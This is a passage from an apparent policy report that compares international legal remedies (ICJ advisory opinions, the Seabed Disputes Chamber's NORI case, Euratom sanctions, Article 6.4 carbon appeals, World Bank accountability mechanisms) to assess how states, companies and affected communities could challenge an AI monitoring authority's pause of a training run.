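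In April 1999 the Court advised, by 14 votes to one, that Cumaraswamy was immune. It added that Malaysia should have told its courts about the Secretary-General's finding and had to make sure he did not bear the costs of the suits. The opinion bound Malaysia as a judgment would have.

A similar section in an AI treaty would largely avoid the limit in Article 34. The authority and the host state could not appear against each other in an ordinary case, but they could both promise in advance to obey an advisory opinion. The ILO's constitution has much the same effect. It refers disputes about ILO conventions to the Court "for decision", so the ILO treats the Court's opinions as binding.

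States can avoid such a promise with a reservation. Romania had a reservation to Section 30 when it stopped another UN expert, Dumitru Mazilu, from travelling to present his work. In 1989 the Economic and Social Council asked for an ordinary opinion instead. The Court agreed that Mazilu was protected, but its opinion did not bind Romania.

Even an ordinary opinion can affect later cases. In 2019 the Court advised that Britain had to end its administration of the Chagos Islands, which Mauritius claims. Two years later, a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea relied on that opinion in a boundary case between Mauritius and the Maldives. According to *Introductory Remarks by Freya Baetens*, the chamber reasoned that the Court's legal findings carry no less weight in an opinion than in a judgment, because the judges take the same care over both. A host state with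 a favourable opinion could therefore use it in an arbitration or a national court, even if the authority ignored it.

### Staff judgments and unequal access

International organisations once used binding opinions as a form of appeal against the tribunals that hear staff complaints. From 1955, a UN employee who lost could ask a committee of member states to put the case to the Court, as could the Secretary-General or any member state. The grounds were narrow, and the committee refused nearly all the employees who applied. The Court gave only three opinions under this procedure before the General Assembly abolished it in 1995.

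Employers that lost a case at the ILO's tribunal, which also serves other organisations, could ask the Court to review the judgment, but employees could not.

The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming projects, used this rule against Ana Teresa Saez García. She had lost her job at a body that IFAD hosted, and in February 2010 the tribunal awarded her two years' pay and damages. IFAD's board asked the Court to find the judgment invalid. In 2012, the Court unanimously upheld the judgment.

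The judges also criticised the procedure. They said that equal access to courts now includes equal access to appeals, and they doubted that a rule dating from 1946 met this standard. IFAD could appear before the Court but Saez García could not, so the Court made IFAD pass on her written statements and held no oral hearing, because only IFAD could have spoken at one. In 2016 the ILO removed the 1946 rule.

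An AI treaty could easily repeat this mistake. It might let a company challenge a pause before a review board, but allow only an authority that lost there to ask the Court for a binding opinion. The Court would then review the company's win in proceedings the company could not join. Giving both sides the same right of appeal would solve this, but companies cannot appeal to the Court, so the appeal would have to go to another body.

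### Asking about the pause

In the invented case, the host state has a good question for the Court, namely whether the authority may pause a run that it merely suspects of breaking the rules. It concerns the meaning of a treaty, and the answer would apply to every later pause.

The Court would be less useful for the company's main defence, that its model was new and the second data centre played no part. Judges can consider facts in an advisory opinion, but they depend on what the participants choose to give them. Because the Court posts the dossier online, the authority would be unlikely to submit intelligence reports, and the company would not want to submit its training code.

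The host state would also have to win a vote. If the treaty draft gave its Council the right to request an opinion, the state would probably need the support of eight of the 15 members. Ordering an inspection takes the same number, so the state might have to persuade governments that had just voted against it. Liberia and Panama did this, but their dispute was about committee seats. Under the November agreement, either the United States or China could block the request.

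A state that lost the vote could ask the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, to request an opinion from the Court. Mauritius did this in 2017 because Britain would not agree to a case over the Chagos Islands, and the Assembly approved the request by 94 votes to 15. A government suspected of helping to build superintelligence might find it harder to get that much support.

The company, the clinic and the researcher could not ask for an opinion. Neither could Cumaraswamy, but the UN supported him, whereas their complaints are against the AI authority itself. The treaty could improve the company's position slightly by giving an association of AI developers a formal advisory role. The Court might then invite the association to submit a statement, as it invited the employers. It would not have to, and an AI authority run entirely by governments would have a weaker case for an exception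 than the ILO had.

### Letting a minority ask

The treaty could remove the need for a majority by obliging the authority to ask whenever enough states want it to. Some national constitutions have a similar rule. In France, 60 members of either house of parliament can send a new law to the Constitutional Council before it takes effect. A clause for an AI treaty might read:

> If one fifth of the member states request it in writing, the Executive Council shall ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on any legal question raised by a ruling or an inspection order. If the Council has not done so within 14 days, it shall be treated as having adopted the question as those states worded it. The authority and its members shall accept the opinion as decisive, and the Council shall reconsider the ruling or order within 14 days of receiving the opinion.

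The clause counts all member states because the Council under the November agreement has only two members, so a fifth of it would be meaningless. The 14-day limit stops the majority from stalling. The Council could still send its own version of the question within that time, and a stricter clause would require it to use the minority's wording. The clause's last sentence would make it harder for the authority to accept an opinion but carry on as before, which the maritime organisation did when it confirmed the old committee's measures. The General Assembly would have to give the authority a standing authorisation like the ILO's. With an agreement like the OPCW's, the minority would still need a majority in the General Assembly.

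The most serious objection is that the United States, China and Russia would see the clause as a way of bringing them before the Court without their consent. They would be partly right, since a binding opinion about an inspection that one of them had requested would settle much of its dispute with the host state. A state that ratified the treaty without a reservation would have consented, but these governments would probably insist on a reservation or stay out of the treaty. Making the opinions non-binding might persuade them to accept the clause, but the Council could then ignore the authoritative answer that the minority obtained.

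Abuse is less of a worry. A group of states might question every ruling to wear the authority down, but a request for an opinion would not suspend any ruling, so it would not give a suspected developer more time. The ILO's experience is also reassuring, because before 2023 its Governing Body had held only three special meetings, in 1932, 1935 and 1970, and its chair had called all three without a minority forcing him to.

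Delay is a harder problem to solve. The authority might revise its training limits several times before an opinion arrived, which could make a question about one limit pointless, though a question about whether the authority may pause training runs on suspicion would still matter. For more urgent questions, the treaty could borrow from the 1986 Vienna Convention on treaties involving international organisations. For certain disputes, that convention lets a state seek an advisory opinion through a body entitled to request one, and if the request fails, either side can go to arbitration. A host state facing a pause would probably prefer to go straight to the arbitrators, who could examine the company's records in private.

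## Companies: appeals against an international regulator

A company harmed by an international organisation's decision normally has to ask a government to object on its behalf, a practice called diplomatic protection. The claim then belongs to the government, which may press it, trade it for something else or drop it. If the government wins compensation, international law does not clearly oblige it to pass the money on to the company. A few treaties instead let companies challenge a regulator themselves. The most useful examples for an AI monitoring authority are the treaties on deep-sea mining, nuclear material in Europe and carbon credits.

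### When a government loses interest

The *Barcelona Traction* case, in which Belgium failed because the company was Canadian, also shows that another government may be unable to take over a claim that the company's own government has dropped. The company supplied electricity in Catalonia but had its registered office in Toronto. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and a Spanish rival acquired the business. Canada protested to Spain for some years and then stopped. Belgium argued that it should therefore be allowed to act. The International Court of Justice disagreed because Canada could still bring the claim and had chosen not to. The Court said that a government alone decides whether to protect a company, and that its reasons may be political and unrelated to the case. The case ended in 1970, 22 years after the bankruptcy, without a ruling on whether Spain had broken the law.

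A government that takes up a claim against an international organisation can't bring it to that Court, so it has to negotiate, which sometimes works. After UN troops in the Congo injured Belgians and damaged their property in the early 1960s, Belgium collected about 1,400 claims. The UN accepted 581 of them and in 1965 agreed to pay 1.5 million dollars. The claimants had no part in the negotiations and no way to challenge the total.

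In the invented case, the company would be asking for help from a host state that itself faces an inspection and possibly a finding of breach. The state might well accept the pause in return for a more lenient inspection, and the company could do nothing about it.

### Deep-sea mining: the Seabed Disputes Chamber

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) puts the minerals of the international seabed under the International Seabed Authority (ISA), an organisation of states. A company may explore for them only if a member state sponsors it and the ISA gives it a contract. Article 187 lets the company take the ISA to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a group of 11 judges within the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS).

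A contractor can sue over the meaning of its contract, or over an act of the ISA that directly affects its legitimate interests. A sponsored applicant can challenge the ISA's refusal to grant it a contract. The Chamber can also award damages if the ISA has acted wrongfully. Under Article 188, either side may take a dispute about the contract to commercial arbitration instead, but the arbitrators must refer any question about the meaning of the convention to the Chamber.

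Under Article 189, the judges have no jurisdiction over the ISA's use of its discretionary powers and may "in no case" substitute their discretion for the ISA's. They also can't strike down its general rules. They can decide whether the ISA breached the contract or the convention by applying a rule to a particular company, and whether it exceeded its jurisdiction or misused its power.

The convention protects contractors better on timing. The ISA may not enforce a fine, or suspend or terminate a contract, until the contractor has had a reasonable opportunity to exhaust its remedies in court. However, emergency orders to prevent serious harm to the marine environment apply at once.

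#### The first case

No company used this route until June 2026. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, owns two contractors: Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), sponsored by Nauru, and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML), sponsored by Tonga. In 2025 the group also applied through an American subsidiary for US permits to mine in international waters. The United States has not joined the convention. Antsygina's *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* explains that the areas in the American application overlap substantially with those NORI and TOML hold under their ISA contracts. Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reports that observers saw the application as an attempt to sidestep the ISA.

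The ISA's Council, its body of member states, ordered an inquiry in July 2025. According to ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), all 21 contractors told the ISA that nothing had put them at risk of breaking their contracts, but the ISA's expert commission still picked out two for "specific attention". In March 2026 the commission asked NORI, among other things, whether it had shared exploration data with outsiders or helped anyone to take seabed minerals outside the convention. NORI had until 31 May to answer.

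NORI asked in April what procedure the commission was following and what legal basis it had for its questions. The commission's chair replied that she could not take a position until the members met. NORI sued on 5 June. It wanted the Chamber to suspend the inquiry until judgment and to stop the ISA from publishing or using any findings. The same commission was also considering whether to recommend extending NORI's 15-year contract, which was due to expire on 22 July.

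The ISA replied that the case was premature because it had only sent a private letter asking questions, and had made no findings of fact and taken no decision. It also argued that choosing whom to question was within its discretion, which Article 189 barred the judges from reviewing.

The Chamber ruled on 18 July, 43 days after NORI filed the case. It accepted that it could not decide whether the ISA's suspicions were justified. But it reasoned that the ISA has no discretion over whether to follow fair procedure, so Article 189 did not prevent the Chamber from hearing a complaint about procedure. It also found that money might not make up for an unfair inquiry, because a company that loses its chance to be heard can't usually get it back.

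The judges unanimously ordered the ISA to respect due process and to give NORI enough information to answer the questions properly, within a reasonable time. They did not suspend the inquiry or block its findings. TOML got a similar order on the same day. These orders are provisional. The Chamber could still decide at the main stage that it lacks jurisdiction, though Antsygina thinks that unlikely.

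The Chamber relied largely on the ISA's own documents to decide what fair procedure meant. The Council had promised "due process, transparency and fairness at every stage" of the inquiry, and earlier papers said that contractors should know in advance what penalties they might face. One warned of an "inherent conflict of interest" when the body that approves contracts also checks compliance. An AI authority that both approved training runs and paused them would have the same conflict. A company would have less to rely on if the authority it was challenging had made no such promises.

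#### A freeze that nearly backfired

The Chamber's president acted before the ruling, which made speed less of a problem than it appears from the dates. On 29 June he called on both sides to avoid any step that might undermine the judges' eventual order. The ISA's lawyers read this broadly and advised the commission to stop work on NORI's extension as well as the questions about the inquiry. NORI had asked the president to intervene, and now risked losing its contract because he had. On 7 July it asked the Chamber to confirm that the extension could go ahead. The ISA then decided to proceed anyway, and NORI withdrew its request.

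The ISA's Council considered the extension on 20 July, two days after the order. Many members stressed that the extension was separate from the inquiry, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026). NORI got five more years. Its lawsuit probably helped, since the ISA had formally promised the judges to keep the extension and the inquiry separate.

A similar freeze could hurt an AI developer whose approval had an end date. If a court ordered the authority to do nothing until judgment, the approval might expire first. The treaty could prevent this by extending an approval until any case about it ended.

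The inquiry continues, and Greenpeace International (2026) complained in August that the Council had set no clear deadline for it. The parent company expects a decision on its American permit by mid-December, according to *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 2026). It can therefore use the ISA's court while preparing to mine without the ISA's permission. A Greenpeace campaigner called the litigation a "distraction tactic". Antsygina thinks it is both a real attempt to protect contractors' rights and a way to gain leverage. That seems right, since a purely tactical case is unlikely to have persuaded 11 judges.

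The judges have not yet addressed the harder question of whether NORI is responsible for what its American sister company does. The two are legally separate. One judge, Kriangsak Kittichaisaree, suggested in a declaration that the Chamber might ask at the main stage whether the group was using that separation to evade the treaty. AI companies could raise the same defence of legal separation. If a sister company ran the undeclared second data centre in the invented case, the developer would say it had no part in whatever happened there.

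#### Taking the pause to a similar chamber

The seabed rules give a company rights because it has signed an agreement with the regulator, so the company in the invented case would first need something like a contract. Under the MIRI treaty draft, it has at most the authority's approval of a run that its government reported. The AI treaty could treat every approval as a contract, or simply name approval holders among those who may sue.

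The company could then make three complaints. First, it could argue that the authority exceeded its jurisdiction by pausing a run on suspicion of a breach, a type of claim that Article 189 expressly allows. Second, it could complain that nobody told it why its model looked like an old one, and NORI's case suggests it would win an order for more information. Third, it could argue that both allegations are false. This is its main defence, but it would probably fail, because the Chamber said it would not take the ISA's place in "evaluating possible instances of non-compliance", and an open investigation into a training run is such an evaluation.

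The company would have a better chance of arguing the facts once the authority had made a final finding of breach and tried to cancel the approval, because judges routinely decide whether a contractor has broken its contract. By then, though, the authority might have held up the run for months.

The rule against carrying out penalties before the case is over would not help, because an AI authority would call a pause an emergency order rather than a penalty, and judges would find it hard to disagree. Even the president's intervention in NORI's case came after 24 days, twice as long as the AI company's entire run would take.

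Damages might be the most valuable part of the seabed model. The convention makes the ISA liable for the actual damage its wrongful acts cause. Under a similar rule, a company that lost weeks of computing to an unlawful pause could recover the cost. The AI drafts include no such rule.

### Euratom: penalties for companies, and a court that can change them

The Euratom Treaty, under which the European Commission inspects nuclear sites, also lets the Commission punish companies directly. Under Article 83 it may impose four sanctions, in order of severity:

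1. a warning
2. the withdrawal of special benefits, such as financial or technical help
3. up to four months under an outside administrator, whom the Commission and the host state choose together
4. the removal of some or all of the company's nuclear material

The company can appeal to the EU's courts without asking its government. The courts have what EU law calls unlimited jurisdiction over these sanctions, so they can reconsider the penalty and replace it with another. Under the seabed rule, by contrast, judges may not replace the regulator's judgement with their own.

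An appeal also suspends the sanction automatically. This is unusual even in Europe, where a Commission decision normally stays in force during a challenge unless a judge orders otherwise. The Commission or a member state concerned can ask the court to enforce an Article 83 sanction immediately, so the regulator has to justify enforcing it before the appeal is decided.

#### Advanced Nuclear Fuels

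In the best-known case, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at Lingen in north-western Germany, mistakenly shipped low-enriched uranium to the United States in 1990 in containers that were supposed to be empty. In August the Commission decided to put the company under administration for four months. The company asked the Court of Justice to annul the decision, but the Court dismissed the case on 21 January 1993.

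The Court upheld a severe sanction for an export that nobody had intended. Under an AI authority, a developer whose staff had misrecorded where a model's parameters came from could therefore not count on good faith to avoid a sanction. The case also took almost two and a half years. If an appeal suspends a sanction for that long, a company can delay a four-month penalty until the reason for it has largely disappeared, so the Commission's right to ask for immediate enforcement is essential to the design.

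#### Racing the court

If the AI treaty copied Article 83 and applied it to pauses, the company could appeal on the afternoon it received the pause and restart its machines that evening, with about six days of training left. The authority would then have to persuade a judge to enforce the pause before the run ended. It probably could, since European judges can make urgent orders within days. But it would have to do this for every pause, and sometimes it would not get the order in time.

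As with appeals by states, automatic suspension makes more sense for an order to give up chips, the closest AI equivalent of the fourth sanction. The chips can stay switched off and under seal while the court considers the case, so the delay puts nobody at risk.

The third sanction may be worth copying. Instead of pausing a run on suspicion, the authority could let it continue while staff examined the records, and put its own administrator in the data centre with the power to stop the machines at any time. This would work for the suspicion about the second data centre, because the administrator could watch what the first data centre sent out. It would not work for the suspicion that the company started from an older model. If that is true, the run is already over the limit for post-training, and every further hour makes the breach worse.

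If a court could reconsider the whole decision, the company could prove its main defence, which the seabed judges would probably refuse to examine. The court could appoint its own experts to compare the new model with the old one. Euratom can offer this kind of review because its members had already agreed to a court with binding authority over them and the Commission. The United States and China share no such court, and neither is likely to accept one just to give AI companies a better appeal.

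### Carbon markets: an appeal that took 15 years

Regulators of carbon credits have faced similar complaints from companies, and governments responded with a panel of experts instead of a court. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a company that cut emissions in a developing country could earn credits and sell them. An Executive Board decided which projects qualified and how many credits each received. If the Board rejected a project, the company could lose its whole investment and had nowhere to appeal.

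Companies pressed for an appeals procedure, and in December 2009 the member states asked the Board to design one. Governments negotiated for several years but could not agree whether to allow appeals only when the Board rejected a project or also when it approved one. Developers cared about rejections, while communities living near a dam or a landfill site needed a way to contest approvals. Drafts exist from 2010 and 2012, but the procedure "ultimately was not adopted", according to a later note by the UNFCCC, the UN's climate body.

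The replacement under the Paris Agreement, the Article 6.4 mechanism, did better. In 2021, before it had approved any projects, the member states wrote a right of appeal into its basic rules. That left only the details to its governing board, the Supervisory Body, which settled them in 2024. The timing probably mattered, because once a regulator is working, governments know who would win or lose from a proposed appeal process and negotiate accordingly. States drafting an AI treaty would be wise to include the right to appeal in the text, even if they left the procedure for later.

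#### How an appeal works

The UNFCCC's *Appeal and grievance processes under the Article 6.4 mechanism*, in force since 2 May 2024, allows appeals by companies taking part in a project, national authorities of the countries involved, and anyone who was entitled to join the local consultation on the project. They can challenge approvals as well as rejections, which settles the earlier dispute over this in favour of the communities. Decisions open to appeal include those on registering, changing or renewing a project and on issuing its credits.

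An appeal normally costs $30,000. The board can waive the fee for vulnerable groups, including local communities and Indigenous peoples. National authorities pay nothing when they contest the use of certain country-specific technical rules. An appellant gets the full fee back if the panel sends the decision back to the board.

The panel can review a decision on four grounds: the board exceeded its powers, applied its rules wrongly or unreasonably, made an error about a material fact, or relied on wrong information from the company or the outside auditor. An error of fact counts even if the board could not have known the truth at the time. The panel starts by trusting the board's findings, but no longer has to once the appellant disputes one.

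| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The appellant files the appeal | 28 days after the board publishes its decision, or 14 if it concerns issuing credits |
| UNFCCC staff check the form | 7 days |
| The panel checks that it may hear the appeal | 7 days |
| The panel rules | 14 days after publication of the appeal |
| The board decides again, if the panel sends the case back | 30 days |

UNFCCC staff choose three experts for each panel from a list of 30. The experts must be independent of the board, and the staff who support the panel may not also work for the board. The panel decides the appeal from written documents and may ask outsiders to clarify them, but the rules do not provide for a hearing. An appellant should therefore put its whole case and all its evidence into the first form.

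The panel can only confirm the board's decision or tell the board to decide again. It cannot award compensation. The board must explain how its new decision deals with the panel's findings, but it does not have to reach a different result.

Filing an appeal immediately suspends the processing of the project. This does little for a company whose project the board has rejected, because the project remains unapproved. It helps opponents of a project much more, because their appeal can delay one the board has approved. Most appellants have 30 days to pay the fee after receiving the bill, and the suspension appears to start before they pay, so someone who never intended to pay could apparently delay a project for a month at no cost.

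#### Grievances

People who suffer harm from a registered project can submit a grievance instead, free of charge. They must live or be based in the country concerned, have a real presence in the affected area, and describe a specific harm to their health, property, environment or other interests. A separate panel of three has 14 days from publication to respond, or longer if it needs more information. It may recommend that the company or the host country remedy the harm, or that the board stop issuing credits until they do. It can't recommend compensation, and its recommendations aren't binding. If the panel asks the host country to act, UNFCCC staff check three months later what the country has done and publish the result.

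The clinic whose records system runs in the sealed data centre would fit these conditions fairly well. But a grievance under Article 6.4 concerns harm from the project, and the authority's own inspectors caused the clinic's loss, so an AI treaty would have to say that people can also complain about the regulator's actions.

By June 2026, UNFCCC's *Appeals and Grievances* listed the forms and reported that 30 experts had been chosen, but it listed no cases. The mechanism is still young, so the lack of listed cases is weak evidence about whether the procedure works.

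#### Appealing against the pause

Of the existing models, this one offers the company the best grounds of review. The company could raise all its arguments, about the facts as well as the authority's powers, and submit evidence the authority had never seen, such as the log of the run's first hours. The carbon rules allow appeals against little beyond the approval or rejection of requests, so the AI treaty would have to add pauses to the list of decisions open to appeal.

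The timetable is still too slow. If the company filed at once and its form was complete, it could expect a ruling after about 28 days and a new decision up to 30 days later. At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour each, a thousand H100 chips would cost 48,000 dollars a day. The twelve-day run would cost about 580,000 dollars, while leaving the chips idle for 58 days would cost nearly 2.8 million. The appeal fee is trivial by comparison, but the company would have little prospect of recovering its losses because the panel can't award compensation.

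A company that was telling the truth would often do better to offer to retrain the model from scratch with inspectors watching from the first step. This would take 12 days and leave no doubt about whether it had used an older model. The appeal would still matter for the suspicion about the second data centre, and for larger runs that take months. It would also give the company bargaining power, since an authority that expected to lose might accept the supervised retraining.

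An AI treaty should be more careful than the carbon rules about letting outsiders suspend an approved run. A competitor could pay 30,000 dollars to hold up a rival for two months. The carbon rules limit this risk by allowing appeals only from people with a link to the project, but a competitor with an office near the data centre might qualify. It would be safer to let a run continue during an outsider's appeal unless the panel found a serious reason to stop it.

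### Suing the host state under an investment treaty

A company can sometimes sue the state that carried out the authority's order instead of challenging the authority. Thousands of investment treaties let foreign investors take a host state to arbitration if it seizes their property or treats them unfairly. After Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear power stations early, the Swedish energy company Vattenfall brought such a claim. Germany settled it and related lawsuits in 2021, agreeing to pay Vattenfall about 1.4 billion euros. This route has serious limits for the paused run. A company normally can't use it against its own country, and the United States and China have no investment treaty with each other. Arbitrators usually award money, so the pause would stay in force, and cases often take years. The host state would argue that it had only done what another treaty required, and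 tribunals have often accepted that a state need not pay for fair, non-discriminatory measures to protect the public. States could also use the AI treaty to bar such claims over its enforcement, because a government that feared a billion-euro award might hesitate to switch off the machines.

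## Affected communities: the World Bank Inspection Panel and similar bodies

A company that challenges a regulator can usually point to a contract, an approval or an investment. The clinic in the invented case, which lost its records system when inspectors sealed a hall of the data centre, has none of these. Development banks have long had this problem, because a loan for a dam or a road affects many people who never dealt with the lender. In 1993 the World Bank became the first to let such people complain to a body independent of its management, the Inspection Panel. Other development banks later set up similar offices, called accountability mechanisms, to investigate complaints from people harmed by their projects.

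### The Narmada dam and the Morse review

In 1985 the World Bank agreed to provide $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam, on the Narmada river in western India, and its canals. The reservoir would displace at least 100,000 people, many of them from tribal communities without formal title to their land. The Bank approved the money without the proper resettlement plan that its own policy required.

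Villagers and activists protested for years against India's Sardar Sarovar dam, which the World Bank was helping to fund. In 1991 the Bank's president asked Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme, to lead an independent review. Morse's team reported in June 1992 that India could not properly resettle everyone under the prevailing conditions and that nobody had adequately assessed the environmental damage. It advised the Bank to step back. The Bank's Board, which represents the member governments, voted to continue if India met certain conditions. In March 1993 India gave up the rest of the Bank's funding and later finished the dam without it.

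The review had happened only because the Bank's president chose to commission it. Campaigners wanted a permanent body that people could approach directly. The US Congress, which was deciding how much to contribute to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries, pressed for one too. The Board created the Inspection Panel by resolution in September 1993. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* describes it as a "political concession" to the communities that the Bank's projects had devastated. The resolution did not amend the Bank's founding treaty, so no parliament had to ratify the Panel. The Board can also change the Panel's powers or abolish it by another resolution.

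### How a complaint proceeds

The Panel has three members, who can never work for the Bank afterwards. Any two or more people in the borrowing country can complain if they share a concern about a project the Bank finances or is considering. They can act through a local representative or, in exceptional cases, a foreign one. They must describe a harm they have suffered or expect to suffer, and they must already have raised it with the Bank's staff. The deadline for complaining is 15 months after the loan closes.

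In the first stage, the Panel has 15 working days to register the complaint, and the Bank's management then has 21 to respond. Management may deny that it broke any policy, or admit that it did and promise to correct the problem. The Panel then has another 21 working days to visit the area, decide whether the complaint is eligible and recommend whether to investigate.

The Board must approve any investigation. It blocked or narrowed several in the 1990s, and in 1999 it agreed not to judge the merits of a complaint when deciding whether to approve an investigation. Disputes continue over which complaints are eligible. The Boards of the World Bank and its sister institutions hired the Task Force on Integration of the World Bank Group Independent Accountability Mechanisms to advise them on merging these mechanisms. Its *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) records that managers recently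 objected when the Panel accepted a complaint about cross-border harm.

Before the investigation starts, the Bank's Dispute Resolution Service has 30 working days to offer mediation between the community and the borrower. If both accept, they have 12 months to reach an agreement, or 18 with an extension. If they fail, the Panel investigates. The Task Force criticised this order because people who have just heard that the Bank may have broken its rules have little reason to choose mediation.

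The Panel investigates only whether the Bank failed to follow its own policies and procedures, and whether that failure caused or might cause serious harm. It does not judge the borrowing government or decide whether the project was a good idea. A community that loses its fields to a dam therefore has no case if the Bank's staff followed every policy, even if those policies served the community badly.

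If the Panel finds a breach that caused harm, management has six weeks to propose an action plan, which the Board then considers. The Panel cannot order or recommend a remedy, although its counterparts at comparable banks can recommend one. It may check whether the Bank has carried out the plan, but only in some higher-risk cases. Filing a complaint does not suspend the project, so construction can continue throughout the process.

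Many affected people never file a complaint. Borrowers do not have to tell them that the Panel exists, and some do not know that the World Bank is paying for the project. The Panel regards itself as a last resort and fears a surge in complaints if it relaxes its rules. The Task Force disagreed, pointing out that the Bank's Grievance Redress Service, a complaints office run by management, already deals with hundreds of complaints a year, which suggests that many people are willing to try management first.

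### What complainants have obtained

The Panel received roughly 130 complaints in its first 25 years and investigated about a quarter of them. It had ten open cases in the Bank's 2026 financial year, fewer per dollar lent than at other development banks.

The Panel's first case is still one of its most successful. In October 1994 four Nepalis complained about Arun III, a large dam planned for a remote valley in eastern Nepal. They argued that the Bank had not properly studied smaller alternatives or the effects on local people. The Panel found that the Bank had not fully followed its policies on environmental assessment, resettlement and indigenous peoples. In August 1995 James Wolfensohn, the Bank's new president, withdrew the Bank's support, citing the risks to Nepal. The complaint stopped the loan, but an Indian state company began building a bigger dam there in 2018.

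The Qinghai case of 1999 also ended the Bank's involvement in a resettlement plan. China planned to use $40 million from the Bank to move about 58,000 poor farmers to an area where Tibetans and Mongols lived. The International Campaign for Tibet, a group based in Washington, complained on behalf of local people who could not safely do so themselves. The Board approved the wider project but held back the money for the resettlement until the Panel had reported. In 2000 the Panel found serious breaches, including a failure to consider other sites. Management offered to do further studies, but several governments on the Board wanted stricter conditions. China withdrew its request in July and said it would pay for the resettlement itself.

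In both cases the Bank had not yet paid, so it could still refuse. The Uganda case shows what the Panel can do when it is too late to prevent the harm. Villagers complained in 2014 and 2015 about a Bank-financed road in the west of the country. They reported that construction workers had sexually abused girls, some of whom had become pregnant. The Bank cancelled its funding for the project in December 2015, and in 2016 the Panel found that staff had failed to assess the risks of bringing in so many workers or to supervise the contractor properly. Management then funded support for the victims and tightened its rules for projects elsewhere. Since 2021 the Bank has also been able to bar contractors that fail to prevent sexual abuse. These changes may protect many more people than the complaint covered.

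Other communities have won a finding from the Panel but little else. In Bolivia, the Panel found that a road project had caused harm because management failed to follow Bank policy. According to Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability*, local people still say they have received no redress.

### The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman

The Panel covers loans to governments. Since 1999 the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) has heard complaints about the business that the World Bank Group does with private companies through the IFC and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), which insures investors against political risks. The CAO's procedure is more favourable to complainants because a single person can complain, and people can try mediation without first persuading anyone that the lender may have broken its rules.

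| | Inspection Panel | CAO |
|---|---|---|
| Must the Board approve each investigation? | Yes | No |
| Can it open a case without a complaint? | No | Yes |
| Can it recommend remedies? | No | Yes |
| Does it monitor action plans? | In some cases | Yes |
| Open cases, 2026 financial year | 10 | 46, including 18 in monitoring |
| Budget, 2026 financial year | $5.4 million | $15.2 million |
| Staff | 10, plus 2 shared | 43 |

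The power to open a case without a complaint matters when victims are too young or too frightened to file one. The CAO used this power in 2020 to open a case on Bridge International Academies, a chain of private schools in Kenya that the IFC had funded, after hearing allegations that staff had sexually abused pupils.

Like the Panel, however, the CAO depends on others to act. The residents in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* sued only after the IFC's management had rejected much of what the CAO found. The CAO's hardest cases arise after the IFC has sold its stake, because the IFC then has little influence over its former client. For example, in 2025 the IFC sold its last shares in a bank that had financed coal plants in the Philippines, and people living near the plants are still seeking a remedy, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026).

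#### The Cambodian borrowers

The IFC's Board went further in June 2026 and overruled the CAO on whether the IFC had broken its rules. The case began with a 2022 complaint on behalf of 18 Cambodians who had borrowed from microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor people. They reported losing land and going hungry, and some families said their children had left school to help repay the debts. The CAO's report, which Human Rights Watch (2026) describes as detailing extensive harm, found that the IFC had not met its obligations when it invested in six of these lenders.

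The IFC's managers replied that its social and environmental policies cover what borrowers do with a loan, such as opening a business that pollutes a river. They said separate consumer protection principles govern how a lender makes the loan and collects the debt. The CAO disagreed, but the Board accepted the managers' reading. In a statement published on 24 June, the Board said there was "no policy noncompliance" (IFC 2026). It still approved a "Special Management Action Plan" for the 18 complainants. Under the plan, the IFC will hire a local facilitator to help them get easier repayment terms and use Cambodia's existing complaint services, and the CAO will monitor the results.

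The Board also told the CAO to suspend its other cases about the treatment of microfinance borrowers and to accept no new ones until the Board had discussed the policy. CAO (2026) lists nine affected cases in Cambodia and one in Rwanda. The CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, resigned the day after the Board's statement. More than 60 non-profit groups and experts called the decision a "dangerous precedent" (Dooley, 2026, *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance*).

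The Board's question was fair, because the scope of a policy is often unclear, and the 18 complainants will get some practical help. But the Board oversees the IFC's investments, so it was settling a dispute about its own institution. Its decision to stop the other cases before deciding what the policy ought to cover is harder to defend. An AI monitoring authority's Executive Council would also be settling a dispute about its own institution if it could tell an investigator that a policy did not apply to the inspection under investigation.

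### The merger of June 2026

On 8 June, two weeks before the Cambodian decision, the Boards voted to merge the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and the CAO into a new Independent Accountability Mechanism. According to World Bank Group (2026), the mechanism will report directly to the Boards. It will investigate complaints, mediate and give advice, under a single head with the rank of vice president.

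In its draft of March 2026, the Task Force judged that all three bodies were working effectively overall and that none was in crisis. It had reviewed a sample of cases and interviewed complainants, borrowers and staff, but had not carried out a formal evaluation. The weaknesses it considered most serious were in the Panel's rules and the late offer of mediation, and the Board could have corrected both without merging the three bodies. Stephanie Amoako of Accountability Counsel, which helps communities file complaints, likewise said in the group's *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms* that integration "isn't strictly needed".

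The stronger argument was that the World Bank Group is combining its public and private lending. Staff who manage environmental and social risks now work in joint teams, and more projects may receive both kinds of finance. When people complained about the Nachtigal dam in Cameroon, the Dispute Resolution Service, the CAO and the African Development Bank's mechanism had to run one mediation under three sets of rules. For a dam in Bhutan, the Board instead chose the Panel and gave people the CAO's longer deadline to complain. Amoako and her colleague Megan Pearson object in *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (TriplePundit, 2026) that this denied the affected communities access to the CAO.

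The evidence on cost is less clear. The CAO's budget comes to about 330,000 dollars for each open case, compared with about 730,000 for the Panel and the Dispute Resolution Service together. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's mechanism had 31 open cases on a budget of 3.3 million dollars. The Task Force warned against relying on such comparisons, because cases vary in difficulty and the World Bank's investigators travel further. At most, the figures support giving the Panel rules more like the CAO's, which the Board could have done separately.

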